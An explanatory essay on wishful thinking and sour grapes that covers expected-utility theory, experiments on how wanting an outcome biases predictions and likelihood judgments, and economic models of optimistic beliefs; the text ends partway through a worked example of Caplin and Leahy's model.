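# Wishful Thinking and Sour Grapes: How Wanting Distorts Belief and How Unattainability Distorts Value

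## Why beliefs and values should be kept apart

Wishful thinking is the error of expecting an outcome because one wants it. Sour grapes is the error of thinking less of a goal because one cannot have it. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) opens with a bride and groom hoping for good weather. If they expect sunshine only because they have planned an outdoor wedding, they are thinking wishfully. Nobody can change the weather, so their wanting a clear sky is no evidence that they will get one.

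The term "sour grapes" comes from Aesop's fable *The Fox and the Grapes*. In the 1912 English version, a hungry fox jumps for some grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them and gives up. It walks away remarking that it had thought the grapes ripe, but "I see now they are quite sour". The fox has learned only that the grapes hang too high, but it lowers its opinion of their taste because of this.

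A sound decision needs separate estimates of how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. In both wishful thinking and sour grapes, one estimate distorts the other. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, call it a rationality "sin" to confuse what one can have with what one wants, and give these two errors as examples. Vartiainen, in the lecture slides *Decision Theory*, expresses wishful thinking as a joke rule of logic: if P implies Q, and Q is fun, then P is true.

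### Probability, utility and the rule that joins them

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is or will be the case, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Two people may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event, and for a war or a financial crisis, as Gilboa and colleagues note, there are too few comparable past cases to settle the probability. Subjective probabilities are still not a matter of taste. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), counts a belief as rational when the person has formed it from the available evidence by methods that tend to give correct results over many cases. In his example, which also fits the wedding, a person estimates the chance of rain a week ahead from how often it rained on that date in earlier years, then revises the estimate in light of the weather on the days in between.

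Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the person's own standards, and need not be an amount of money or pleasure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of the modern theory in the 1940s, derived it from choices among lotteries. Their method assigns one number to the best outcome and another to the worst. For any outcome in between, it finds the probability p at which the person would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of the outcome is then p times the best number plus (1 − p) times the worst. The numbers therefore already reflect the person's caution about risk. Elster's example is someone who is indifferent between a sure 60 and a 75 per cent chance of 100 with nothing otherwise. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 has a utility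 of 1, the sure 60 has a utility of 0.75 for that person, who has no reason to lower the gamble's value again for being risky.

The expected-utility rule combines the two quantities. For each available act, multiply the probability of each outcome by its utility and add the products:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Expected utility theory holds that people should choose the act with the highest total value, with each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this as an account of how people should choose, not how they do. The encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rival theories lists four main problems for it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Even if all four are serious, none is a reason to think rain less likely because a wedding is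 at stake.

An expected-utility calculation gives sound advice only if its probabilities and utilities are each right independently. This is the reason for the separation rule, under which neither the utility nor the probability of an outcome should change the other where a person cannot influence that outcome. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a homeowner deciding whether to insure against a hurricane. Whether a hurricane comes is a "state of the world", which she does not choose, and although she would much rather have no hurricane, it would be a category mistake to let that preference determine which state she expects. At a probability of 0.01, she should insure if paying the premium costs her less than about 1 per cent of the utility she would lose by going without compensation. If she dreads the storm so much that she lowers her estimate to 0.005, her cut-off also halves, and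 she turns down a premium costing 0.8 per cent of that loss, which she should pay.

### A venture and a safe job

Suppose a woman can put her savings and a year of her time into a venture whose success depends on a licensing decision she cannot influence. Success has a utility of 100 for her and failure −40. She also has the offer of a safe job with a utility of 10. By the lottery construction, she would be indifferent between the job and a gamble that gives her the venture's success with a probability of about 0.357 and its failure otherwise, since 140 × 0.357 − 40 ≈ 10. This probability is her break-even point.

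| Case | Probability of success | Utility of success | Value of the venture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance 0.35, sound estimate | 0.35 | 100 | 35 − 26 = 9 | Job |
| True chance 0.35, wishful thinking | 0.45 | 100 | 45 − 22 = 23 | Venture |
| True chance 0.40, sound estimate | 0.40 | 100 | 40 − 24 = 16 | Venture |
| True chance 0.40, sour grapes | 0.40 | 75 | 30 − 24 = 6 | Job |

The wishful thinker takes a venture she believes is worth 23. It is worth 9, and the job she gave up is worth 10, so her mistake leaves her 1 worse off. Sour grapes leaves her 6 worse off, because she takes the job when the venture is worth 16. Wishful thinking can also do more harm than sour grapes. If the true chance of success were 0.25 and wishful thinking raised her estimate to 0.36, she would choose a venture worth −5 over the job and end up 15 worse off. Many distortions do no harm because they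 don't change her choice. If the true chance is 0.40, she still chooses correctly however much she overestimates it, or if she undervalues the prize but still puts it above 85.

In both errors she counts one consideration twice. A modest chance of success already lowers the value of the venture, because she multiplies the value of the prize by 0.40 before adding it in. If she also values the prize less because the chance is modest, as in sour grapes, she discounts for the same chance again. In wishful thinking she counts the size of the prize twice, once as the value of the prize and once by raising her estimate of the probability.

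Elster sees something like the venture in child custody disputes. Most parents are risk-averse about custody and would prefer joint custody to an even chance of full custody or none, so he attributes frequent litigation to parents who overestimate their chances because they want to win. This is a conjecture, and a parent with an overconfident lawyer would behave the same way.

### Elster's blocked arrows

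Elster has drawn rational choice as a diagram, with arrows from desires and beliefs to action and from information to beliefs. He blocks the direct arrow from desires to beliefs to rule out wishful thinking. He also blocks the arrow from beliefs to desires, which would rule out sour grapes, but calls this block more controversial.

The arrows stand for causes as well as for good reasons, so a belief can be correct and still fail the test of rationality. Elster reports that both smokers and non-smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, but that smokers also discount the risks in a self-serving way. If the two biases happened to cancel out, a smoker would hold the same belief as an unbiased observer, but Elster would still not count it as proof of rationality.

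The case against letting desires influence beliefs is easy to make. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (2011) points out that wanting something to occur can be a reason to decide to make it occur but is no reason to believe that it has occurred. In forming beliefs, a person tries to fit what she accepts to how things are, while in deciding what to do, she may try to change how things are. Conversely, he adds, evidence that something will happen is a reason to expect it but not a practical reason to bring it about. This leaves open whether she may give up a desire that has no prospect of being satisfied.

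Elster's *Sour Grapes* explains why keeping desires from shaping beliefs is easier to defend than keeping beliefs about what is attainable from shaping desires. A rational belief is grounded in the available evidence, but it is much less clear what would make a desire rational, since a person can't look up how much she ought to want something. Elster proposes that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs, and he bases his theory of adaptive preferences (preferences shaped by which options a person believes are available) on this proposal.

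In *Either, Or*, Fioretti (2009) doubts that beliefs and values can be fully separated. He grants that, on the usual view, the fox should have revised its estimate of its chances of reaching the grapes, but not how much it valued them. But he cites experiments on preference reversal, in which people choose one of two bets and then set a higher selling price on the other. They attend to the chance of winning when they think about betting and to the prize when they think about selling. He also quotes the mathematician Glenn Shafer's view that "goals are more attractive when they are feasible".

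The reversals are good evidence that people do not keep the two estimates apart, but weaker evidence that they don't need to, since a common habit can still lead to bad decisions. Shafer's remark is true of goals as things to pursue, and the expected-utility rule already accounts for it. The venture is worth pursuing at a chance of 0.40 but not at 0.05, even though the prize is worth 100 in both cases. Fioretti's case is stronger for fundamental choices about how to live, or a firm's strategy for an uncertain future, where people have no settled utilities and work out what they value while they find out what is possible.

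### What the rule permits

The separation rule covers only outcomes that the person cannot influence. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) give the example of a runner whose desire to win a race makes her train harder. The training makes her likelier to win, so she is right to expect it more. Similarly, if the venture depended partly on the woman's own work, and she would work hard enough to raise its chance from 0.35 to 0.45, then 0.45 would be the correct figure and 23 the correct value, minus the cost of the extra work. Her estimate must be based on the effort she will really make. People can overrate their control over events, but Krizan and Windschitl treat that as a separate question from wishful thinking.

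Gilboa and colleagues show how to keep the rule intact even here. A homeowner who can take precautions against fire can affect whether one breaks out, so "fire" and "no fire" cannot serve as states of the world. They instead define each state by what would happen with and without the precautions. In one state, there is no fire whatever she does; in another, fire breaks out only if she neglects the precautions. She cannot influence which state is true, and she should estimate their probabilities without regard to her hopes.

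Desire can also reasonably affect how much evidence a person gathers. It makes sense to look harder before buying a house than before choosing between two bottles of wine at the same price. Playing on the saying that the wish is father to the thought, Elster calls desires only the "grandfather" of beliefs in this case, because they affect how much information a person collects and the information then shapes the belief. In the venture example, suppose the woman, at a true chance of 0.35, could learn the licensing decision in advance. She would take the venture after a yes and the job after a no. Her expected utility would be 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 10 = 41.5, against 10 without the knowledge, so she should give up as much as 31.5 to get it. If every utility were a tenth of the size, she should give up no more than 3.15. But once she has the answer, the stakes are no reason to interpret it differently.

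A person can learn something about a goal by failing to reach it. Aesop's fox claims to have done this when it says what it sees *now*. If it had jumped high enough to notice green skins, its lower opinion would rest on evidence. In McCune's literal translation of Phaedrus's Latin verse, the fox says the grapes are not yet ripe, and the moral is for people who "lighten with words what they are not able to do". If the founders of the venture turned the woman away and she noticed in the process that they quarrel constantly, she would be right to lower the value she puts on the prize from 100 to 75. She can check herself by asking whether she would have lowered it as much if she had discovered the quarrels after they accepted her.

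An option's availability can sometimes be evidence about its value. Vartiainen argues that Groucho Marx, who would not care to join a club that accepts people like him, violates the independence of desirability from feasibility, as the fox does. But Groucho may not be violating it, because he can infer something about the club's standards from its willingness to take him.

### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular one

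The fox in the fable may have stopped wanting the grapes, or it may want sweet grapes as much as ever and have come to believe, falsely, that these are sour. Richard Holton separates these two readings in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*. On the second reading, the fox believes the grapes are sour because that belief is comfortable. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Wishful thinking is one kind.

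Not every motive in reasoning favours a particular conclusion. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular one. (Kunda uses the term "motivated reasoning" for both.) The woman with the venture may want to know whether the licence will come through, or she may want to conclude that it will. Wanting to know is also a desire, and it affects what she ends up believing, but it favours neither answer, so it does not break the separation rule.

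To study accuracy goals, experimenters make being wrong matter more without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. In the studies Kunda reviews, people told this relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and less on starting figures when they estimated probabilities. Philip Tetlock found that the announcement helped only if people heard it before they saw the information. Wanting the truth is also not always enough, because a person must have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways and, as a result, gave more weight to irrelevant details.

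On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they can. The bias enters through their search for support. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well academically may recall more of her successes than her failures and work out a theory of why her character suits her to study, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. She thinks she is being objective. Strong evidence against her will often force her to give way, so motivated reasoning has limits that simply believing what one likes would not.

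Krizan and Windschitl argue that wishful thinking has a further limit in forecasts, because people know that the outcome will show whether they were right. Someone predicting whether she will get a licence, which card will be drawn or who will win an election may restrain her optimism for fear of being wrong or badly disappointed. Someone who rates her own character generously may never have to confront a test of it. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for motivated reasoning in general compelling, but they hold that it does not settle whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it.

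## Wanted outcomes: biased guesses and unbiased probabilities

In 1932, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the American presidential election, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl cite this survey and many later ones like it in their 2007 review of the evidence on wishful thinking. In American presidential elections from the 1950s to about 1980, voting intentions and forecasts correlated at between 0.42 and 0.68, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sports fans are similar. When the psychologist Elisha Babad questioned more than 1,000 soccer fans before a game, 93 per cent predicted a win for their own team. In *Wishful Thinking* (1991), Babad and Katz found that Israeli fans were just as partisan when told to be objective, and bet on their teams against their own financial interest.

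These figures show that people tend to expect what they want, but not whether the wanting causes the expecting. A voter whose newspaper praises Hoover and plays down Roosevelt's support may come both to like Hoover and to expect him to win, without either attitude affecting the other. People can also come to support a candidate because they expect him to win, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. Researchers could separate these possibilities by questioning the same voters several times, but Krizan and Windschitl found few studies that had done so. The bets are harder to explain without wishful thinking, because a bettor has a reason to be impartial. Even so, a fan usually knows more about his own team than about its opponents, and could overrate its chances for that reason alone.

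Overoptimism alone doesn't show that desire distorts belief, either. A roulette player may be too confident about her number because she thinks it is "due" after a long absence, a mistake about chance that she would also make about a number she hadn't bet on. To test whether desire itself changes expectations, an experimenter has to control what people want while keeping their evidence the same.

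### Cards that win or lose a point

In 1951 the psychologist R. W. Marks used packs of cards to test whether children's predictions depend on what they want to happen. She used five pairs of packs. Both packs in a pair held the same proportion of picture cards, which ranged from 10 per cent in one pair to 90 per cent in another. Drawing a picture card won the child a point with one pack and lost the child a point with the other. Marks told the child the proportion of picture cards, asked whether the child expected to draw one, and then let the child draw. Marks stressed that she wanted to know what the child really believed would happen.

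The child had the same information about both packs, so any difference in her answers had to come from the points. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Averaged over all the proportions, 61 per cent of the students expected the marked card when it would win points and 48 per cent when it would lose them.

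The psychologist Julian Rotter soon objected that these participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wished for, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Later experimenters therefore told people to aim for accuracy or paid them for correct predictions, and the effect persisted. Participants also usually drew the cards themselves and might have felt that they could influence the draw, which would make some optimism reasonable from their point of view. Budescu and Bruderman tested this by having the experimenter choose the cards for some participants. This made no difference to the predictions in two experiments, but it did in a third, where the same people went through both procedures and could compare them.

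### Predictions and probabilities

The children and students in these experiments made outcome predictions, in which they said what would happen ("a picture"). Other experimenters asked for likelihood judgments, in which people said how probable an outcome was ("30 per cent"). In their review, Krizan and Windschitl pooled each kind of forecast separately and got very different results.

For outcome predictions in games of chance, Krizan and Windschitl report an odds ratio of 2.26 across 12 samples with 841 participants. In Irwin's data, for example, 61 students expected the card for every 39 who did not when it won points, which gives odds of about 1.56. When it lost points, the odds were 48 to 52, or about 0.92. Dividing 1.56 by 0.92 gives an odds ratio of 1.7, and a ratio of 1 would mean that desire made no difference. With the pooled ratio of 2.26, people who predicted an unwanted card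 on half of the draws would predict a wanted one on about 69 per cent. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's children out of the pooled ratio because their odds ratio of 15.9 was so far from all the others. The ratio was 2.09 in studies that stressed or paid for accuracy and 2.31 in the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

For likelihood judgments in games of chance, the pooled effect of wanting an outcome was g = 0.01 across nine samples. Here g is the gap between two average estimates divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual estimates typically vary. If the standard deviation were about 15 percentage points, a g of 0.01 would be a gap of 0.15 of a point, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.12, would be a gap of less than 2 points. The individual results were scattered, and about half leaned towards pessimism. In one exception,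 Biner and colleagues offered people a hamburger if they picked the winning card out of ten, and hungry participants were more confident than others that they would pick it.

Few experimenters had studied likelihood judgments about more realistic events, such as contests. Here Krizan and Windschitl found a small effect of g = 0.20 across five samples, or 3 percentage points on the same assumption. This may be too high, because they had to leave out two experiments that showed no effect but were reported without enough figures to include. The results also varied widely. Price divided students into two arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each team rated its own thrower's chances 3 to 10 points higher than the other team did. In a trivia contest that Krizan and Windschitl ran themselves, people who stood to earn more if their teammate won were too optimistic about easy categories, such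 as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. These errors cancelled out. Participants seem to have considered how well their teammate would do but neglected that the opponent faced the same questions.

### Bar-Hillel and Budescu's failures to find the effect

Much of the evidence on likelihood judgments comes from *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995), which reports seven studies that looked for wishful thinking. In four of them, participants saw a grid of squares or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. The next two studies used short stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more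 appealing did not make readers think it was more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when the researchers promised a prize that depended on which side won.

In the last study, participants estimated the probability that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would receive a ticket for a $75 lottery if it did, and others if it did not. The two groups' estimates did not differ. Bar-Hillel and Budescu had also offered $20 to the most accurate participant, and they acknowledged that this might have suppressed a bias. They concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how probable people judge an event to be from a given body of evidence.

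In *Predicting World Cup Results* (2007), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar later tried again with soccer, a subject on which people are notoriously partisan. They asked people for the probabilities that various teams would win their next match, and promised each participant money if one randomly chosen team won. This time, participants gave their target team a better chance than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. But when the experimenters dropped the money and only described a team as "of special interest", they found an effect of very similar size. Drawing attention to a team was apparently enough to make it seem more likely to win, so the original result is no longer good evidence of wishful thinking. Other experiments that attach a prize to one side of a contest may have the same weakness.

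Attention is a less plausible explanation of the card results. A card that loses a dollar should stand out about as much as a card that wins one, yet people predict losing cards less often than cards with no money attached.

### Guessing in a hopeful direction

The two sets of results seem to conflict, because anyone who thinks a marked card has a 40 per cent chance of coming up should predict an unmarked one. But people forecasting a series of chance events often match their predictions to the probabilities, calling the rarer event about as often as it occurs. If four of ten cards are marked, someone who always predicts an unmarked card will be right 60 per cent of the time, while someone who predicts a marked card on 40 per cent of the draws will be right only 52 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). People who match probabilities have to choose when to call the less likely card,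 and hope can influence that choice.

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues built on this in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010) with an explanation they call biased guessing. On this account, people weigh the evidence fairly, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, they tend to guess the outcome they want. The team compared this with three other explanations. Experimenters who knew which card was valuable might have hinted at the answer in how they asked the question. Desire might make the evidence seem stronger, so that "4 out of 10" feels like more when the four cards are good ones. Or people might require less evidence to predict a pleasant outcome than an unpleasant one.

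In one version of the card experiment, a computer showed the value of each card to the participant but not to the experimenter, to keep the experimenter from giving hints. Fifteen students went through 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck had two kinds of marking, and one of them could be worth $1, nothing or minus $1. Students also earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. The bias was as strong as before, and strongest when the deck was evenly split.

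In the next experiment, the team replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A participant might learn that she would gain $1 if the answer was the whale, whatever she predicted. If desire made the evidence seem stronger or lowered the amount that people required, it should have had at least as much effect here, since half-remembered facts are easier to interpret in a favorable way than a count of cards. If people were only making hopeful guesses, the bias should have shrunk, because anyone who leaned slightly towards the lion would contradict herself by answering "whale". The bias shrank to a level that chance could explain. It returned when the team added questions that people had almost no basis for answering, such as whether Paris established its first police force in 1676 or 1667.

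| Task | Option wins $1 | No money on it | Option loses $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: share of predictions for the option | 68.7% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary trivia: share of predictions | 57.9% | 54.0% | 52.3% |
| Near-impossible trivia: share of predictions | 48.3% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Cards: average rating on a likelihood slider | 52.8% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which some participants moved a slider between the two markings instead of choosing one. Their ratings differed by 5 points between winning and losing cards, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who had to choose one marking, the difference was about 35 points. With the near-impossible trivia, people who later gave probabilities for the same answers mostly said 50 per cent, and the money had no detectable influence on these estimates.

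Finally, the team gave 44 students two sliders for each deck, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their "hunch or intuition". Assessments were unbiased, while hunches leaned towards the cards that would win money. This is the most direct support for biased guessing, but the instructions had told students that their hunches could differ from their assessments. The result therefore shows which way reported hunches lean, but not how often people rely on hunches unprompted. The lean was also smaller than in ordinary predictions, and students were no more reluctant to back a losing card than a neutral one. The trivia evidence is also limited, because although the bias was significant for the near-impossible questions and not for the ordinary ones, the difference between the two was not significant.

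If biased guessing is the right explanation, much of the classic evidence for wishful thinking involves no mistaken belief. On an evenly split deck, either prediction has the same chance of earning the 25 cents, so a student loses nothing by naming the card she hopes for. She can do so while believing that the chance is exactly one half, without breaking the separation rule. On an uneven deck, naming the card she hopes for can cost her money. If four cards in ten have the wanted marking, predicting it earns 10 cents on average, while predicting the other marking earns 15.

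### Toy cars and robots

Cards and trivia involve different kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can know which card will come up, because it depends on chance, whereas the loudness of a whale is a fact that the participant does not know. Most forecasts outside the laboratory combine the two. A baseball fan does not know exactly how good the teams are, and luck also affects the game. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore staged races between toy cars on a sloping board so that they could vary chance and ignorance separately.

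Each of 53 students was randomly assigned to a blue or yellow team and earned points towards a snack whenever one of that team's cars won. Before each race, the student could handle the two cars and then predicted the winner. Some pairs looked equally fast. In others, one car was visibly newer and better made and usually won. Each pair raced once on smooth, narrow tracks and once down a lane full of posts, rough strips and lumps of dried caulk. The obstacles made the results more random, and the outcome went against appearances in 18 per cent of races on the rough lanes, compared with 4.2 per cent on the smooth tracks.

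Students were biased towards their own team. When the cars looked equally fast, they predicted a yellow win in 75 per cent of races if they were on the yellow team and in 43 per cent if they were on the blue team. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10 and 2 per cent, and when the yellow car looked faster, they were 85 and 83 per cent. Desire had the most influence when the evidence was balanced, as the guessing explanation implies.

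The evidence for the other half of the explanation was weaker. The team had preregistered the prediction that the bias would be larger on the rough lanes, where luck made it easier to regard a prediction as a guess, but it was about as strong on the smooth tracks. Adding so many obstacles that the slower-looking car won a third of the uneven races did not change the bias. In another version, a sign over the course read either "Opportunity Parkway", with a rainbow and a pot of gold, or "Hazard Parkway", with barbed wire and a skull. The signs made no difference either.

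To check that this was not specific to toy cars, the team ran an online game with 256 people. Two robots each held up a grid of 400 coloured squares for four seconds, and participants predicted which grid had more of a given colour. Each participant had their own robot and had to do a dull spelling task whenever it lost. For some participants, the computer counted the whole grid. For the rest, it counted only a randomly chosen eighth, so the robot with the better grid could lose. Here randomness did increase the bias, from roughly 13 percentage points to 20. When the team pooled all their studies, however, the effect of randomness was small and not statistically significant, and a test comparing the two hypotheses moderately favoured no effect.

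These results correct the 2010 explanation in two ways. People predicted hopefully in every study, even when there was almost no randomness, so randomness is not what allows them to do it. The bias also appeared in the robot game when one grid had a visible advantage, so it is not confined to questions that leave people with nothing to go on. The car races have weaknesses that the 2010 card experiments avoided. Participants were not paid for accuracy, so Rotter's objection applies again, and the experimenters knew which team each student was on. Hints from experimenters are an unlikely explanation of the bias as a whole, though, because the robot game had no experimenter in the room.

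### Two questions about the same game

The 2010 explanation also attributed the gap between predictions and likelihood judgments to the form of the answer. Someone who must pick one of two outcomes may have to guess, whereas a sliding scale lets her say the chances are nearly even. Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested this in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* by allowing only two answers to both the prediction question and the likelihood question.

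In one study, 269 students watched about six minutes of film from a close college basketball game. A coin flip assigned each student a team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The film stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind. Half of the students then answered which team would win, and the other half answered which team was more likely to win. Logically, these questions have the same answer, but 75 per cent of the students asked to predict the winner named their own team, compared with 49 per cent of those asked which team was more likely to win. In the second group, students assigned the white team picked the red team about as often as students assigned the red team did.

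Park and colleagues concluded that the wording matters more than the number of possible answers. "Who will win?" seems to leave room for a hunch, while "Who is more likely to win?" sounds like a request to assess the evidence. In a separate study, 101 people imagined a co-worker asking one of these questions about a football game, and they rated "Who will win?" as more of a request for a hunch. The difference was modest, about half a point on a five-point scale, but it suggests that asking for a probability is an easy way to reduce the bias.

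In a second contest, students followed an obstacle race through still pictures in which a runner named Hobie always had a narrow lead over one named Cody. The experimenters assigned each student a runner, and students whose runner lost would have to do an unpleasant writing task. The prediction question again produced more bias, but only among Cody's supporters. Of these, 82 per cent predicted that he would win, while 44 per cent said he was more likely to win. Hobie's supporters gave much the same answers to both questions, because the evidence already favoured the runner they wanted.

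But this time even the likelihood judgments were biased. After seeing the same pictures, 44 per cent of Cody's supporters thought he was more likely to win, compared with 15 per cent of Hobie's supporters. The difference remained when people answered on a sliding scale. In a follow-up where everyone supported Cody, Park and colleagues also removed the word "more" from the likelihood question, in case it had prompted people to compare the runners. Again, fewer people favoured Cody when asked about likelihood than when asked for a prediction. So desire can bias likelihood judgments too, though it seems to bias them less than guesses, and how much seems to depend on the task.

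A person can also make a sound estimate of a probability and still act on a hopeful prediction. Park and colleagues cite a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30 per cent. This shows that people's predictions can differ from their probability estimates outside the laboratory, though it is not evidence of wishful thinking, because the study did not vary what the experts wanted. In the basketball study, the students also made a practical choice that depended on the result, and these choices closely followed the pattern of their predictions. The woman considering the venture might therefore correctly estimate the chance of a licence at 0.35 and still prepare as though it were coming, in which case she would not benefit from her accurate estimate.

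Park and colleagues suggest that the race, unlike the basketball game, biased likelihood judgments because its participants had been told in advance that they would make a prediction. This may have led them to look at the pictures hopefully from the start. This is a guess, since the two studies differed in many other respects, but it would fit Bar-Hillel and Budescu's view that desire acts on the evidence before people turn it into a probability. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, by Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, reports an equally early effect, in which people were worse at recognising patterns that could bring them an electric shock or a loss of money.

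## Pleasant beliefs and their costs: models and tests

Someone who expects an electric shock suffers while waiting for it, even if it never comes. Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread people feel now because of what they believe about the future. The expected-utility rule leaves this out. It uses probabilities only to weight outcomes, so a false probability can lead a person to choose badly but can't please her. If beliefs can also please or frighten her, she gains something by expecting what she wants.

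The idea is much older than the models. Jeremy Bentham counted expectation among the main sources of pleasure and pain, and the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons held that people care about the future only because thinking about it affects how they feel now. In 1987 George Loewenstein used anticipation to explain why people hurry to get something unpleasant over with and put off something pleasant to savour it. In experiments, people pay to shorten the wait for an electric shock, which suggests that they dislike the wait as well as the shock.

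Anticipatory utility gives people a motive for optimism, but if pleasant beliefs had no downside, everyone would be certain of getting what they wanted. Economists disagree about what the downside is, so they make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter pays people to be right.

### Optimism that leads to worse decisions

Pleasant but false beliefs can lead to bad decisions. In a model by George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), a worker takes a job in a dangerous industry and then plays down the risk of an accident, because fear is unpleasant. She feels better but may not bother with safety equipment.

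Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) turned this trade-off into a general theory. In their model, a person's wellbeing is the average of how she feels over time, and how she feels at any moment depends partly on what she expects. She holds whichever beliefs make this average highest, given that she will act on them. If she enjoys expecting to be rich next year, for example, she also saves as though she will be rich.

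A simple case shows why some optimism is always beneficial in a model like this. Suppose a woman gains one unit of pleasure for each unit by which she overestimates her future income, and loses half the square of the error through the worse decisions that result. The error is squared because small mistakes hardly matter. Someone who ought to save 1,000 a month, for example, loses very little by saving 990. An error of 0.1 brings her 0.1 of pleasure and a loss of 0.005. An error of 1 is best for her, because any further optimism would add more loss than pleasure. If mistakes become five times as harmful, the best error falls to 0.2. The theory's main testable prediction is that the bias should shrink as mistakes become more harmful.

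All-or-nothing choices restrain optimism much less. The woman with the venture has a true chance of success of 0.35, which makes the venture worth 9 to her and the job 10. She takes the venture if she believes the chance is above 0.357, and this mistake lowers her expected payoff by 1 whether she believes 0.36 or 1. If she gives equal weight to what she anticipates and what she gets, an accurate belief brings her 10 of each, for a total of 20. Certainty of success brings her 100 in anticipation and 9 in expected payoff, for a total of 109. Certainty is therefore the best belief in the model, which is hard to accept as a description of anyone considering a real venture. The only other restriction is that she cannot believe in something impossible, so she may be sure that her lottery ticket will win, but not if she has no ticket.

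Brunnermeier and Parker describe this calculation as unconscious. They suggest that people might begin a task with an optimistic thought ("This paper will be easy to write") and examine it harder when more depends on it. They note that weather forecasters and bookmakers, who have a lot to lose from errors, make very accurate predictions. But forecasters and bookmakers also have far better evidence than most people, and the later experiments suggest that this could be the real reason for their accuracy.

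### A price for departing from the evidence

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, in *Wishful Thinking* (2019), object that the earlier models divide a person into two selves. One self knows the true probabilities and uses them to pick the most rewarding false ones, and the other believes the false ones and acts on them. In Caplin and Leahy's model, a belief instead becomes harder to hold the further it departs from what an unbiased expert would say, and the person does not weigh the mistakes her beliefs may cause later.

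Let p be the objective probability of each outcome, u its utility and q the probability that the person chooses to believe. She chooses q to maximise

Σ q·u − (1/θ) Σ q·ln(q/p)

where Σ means "add up over all outcomes" and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum on the left is the pleasure of anticipation. The sum on the right is zero if she believes the objective probabilities, and it grows as her beliefs become easier for the evidence to contradict. The number θ (theta) measures how easily she can bend her beliefs. At a θ of zero she can't bend them at all.

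The solution takes a few steps. If she raises her probability for one outcome slightly, her anticipation rises at the rate u, and her cost rises at the rate (1/θ)(ln(q/p) + 1). Her probabilities must add up to 1, so she can raise one only by lowering another. At the best set of beliefs, no such shift helps her, which means that u − (1/θ)(ln(q/p) + 1) has the same value for every outcome. Call this value k. Rearranging gives ln(q/p) = θu − (θk + 1), so each q equals p times e^(θu) times a constant that is the same for all outcomes. The constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1, and so

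qᵢ = pᵢe^(θuᵢ) ÷ (p₁e^(θu₁) + p₂e^(θu₂) + … + pₙe^(θuₙ))

In words, she multiplies each probability by the exponential of theta times the outcome's utility, and then rescales. Suppose there is an objective chance of 0.30 of a prize with a utility of 1, the alternative has a utility of 0, and θ is 1. The prize gets 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815, and the alternative gets 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. Dividing 0.815 by their sum, 1.515, gives a belief of about 0.54. Other beliefs would leave her worse off:

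| Believed chance of the prize | Pleasure of anticipation | Cost of the distortion | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (the evidence) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

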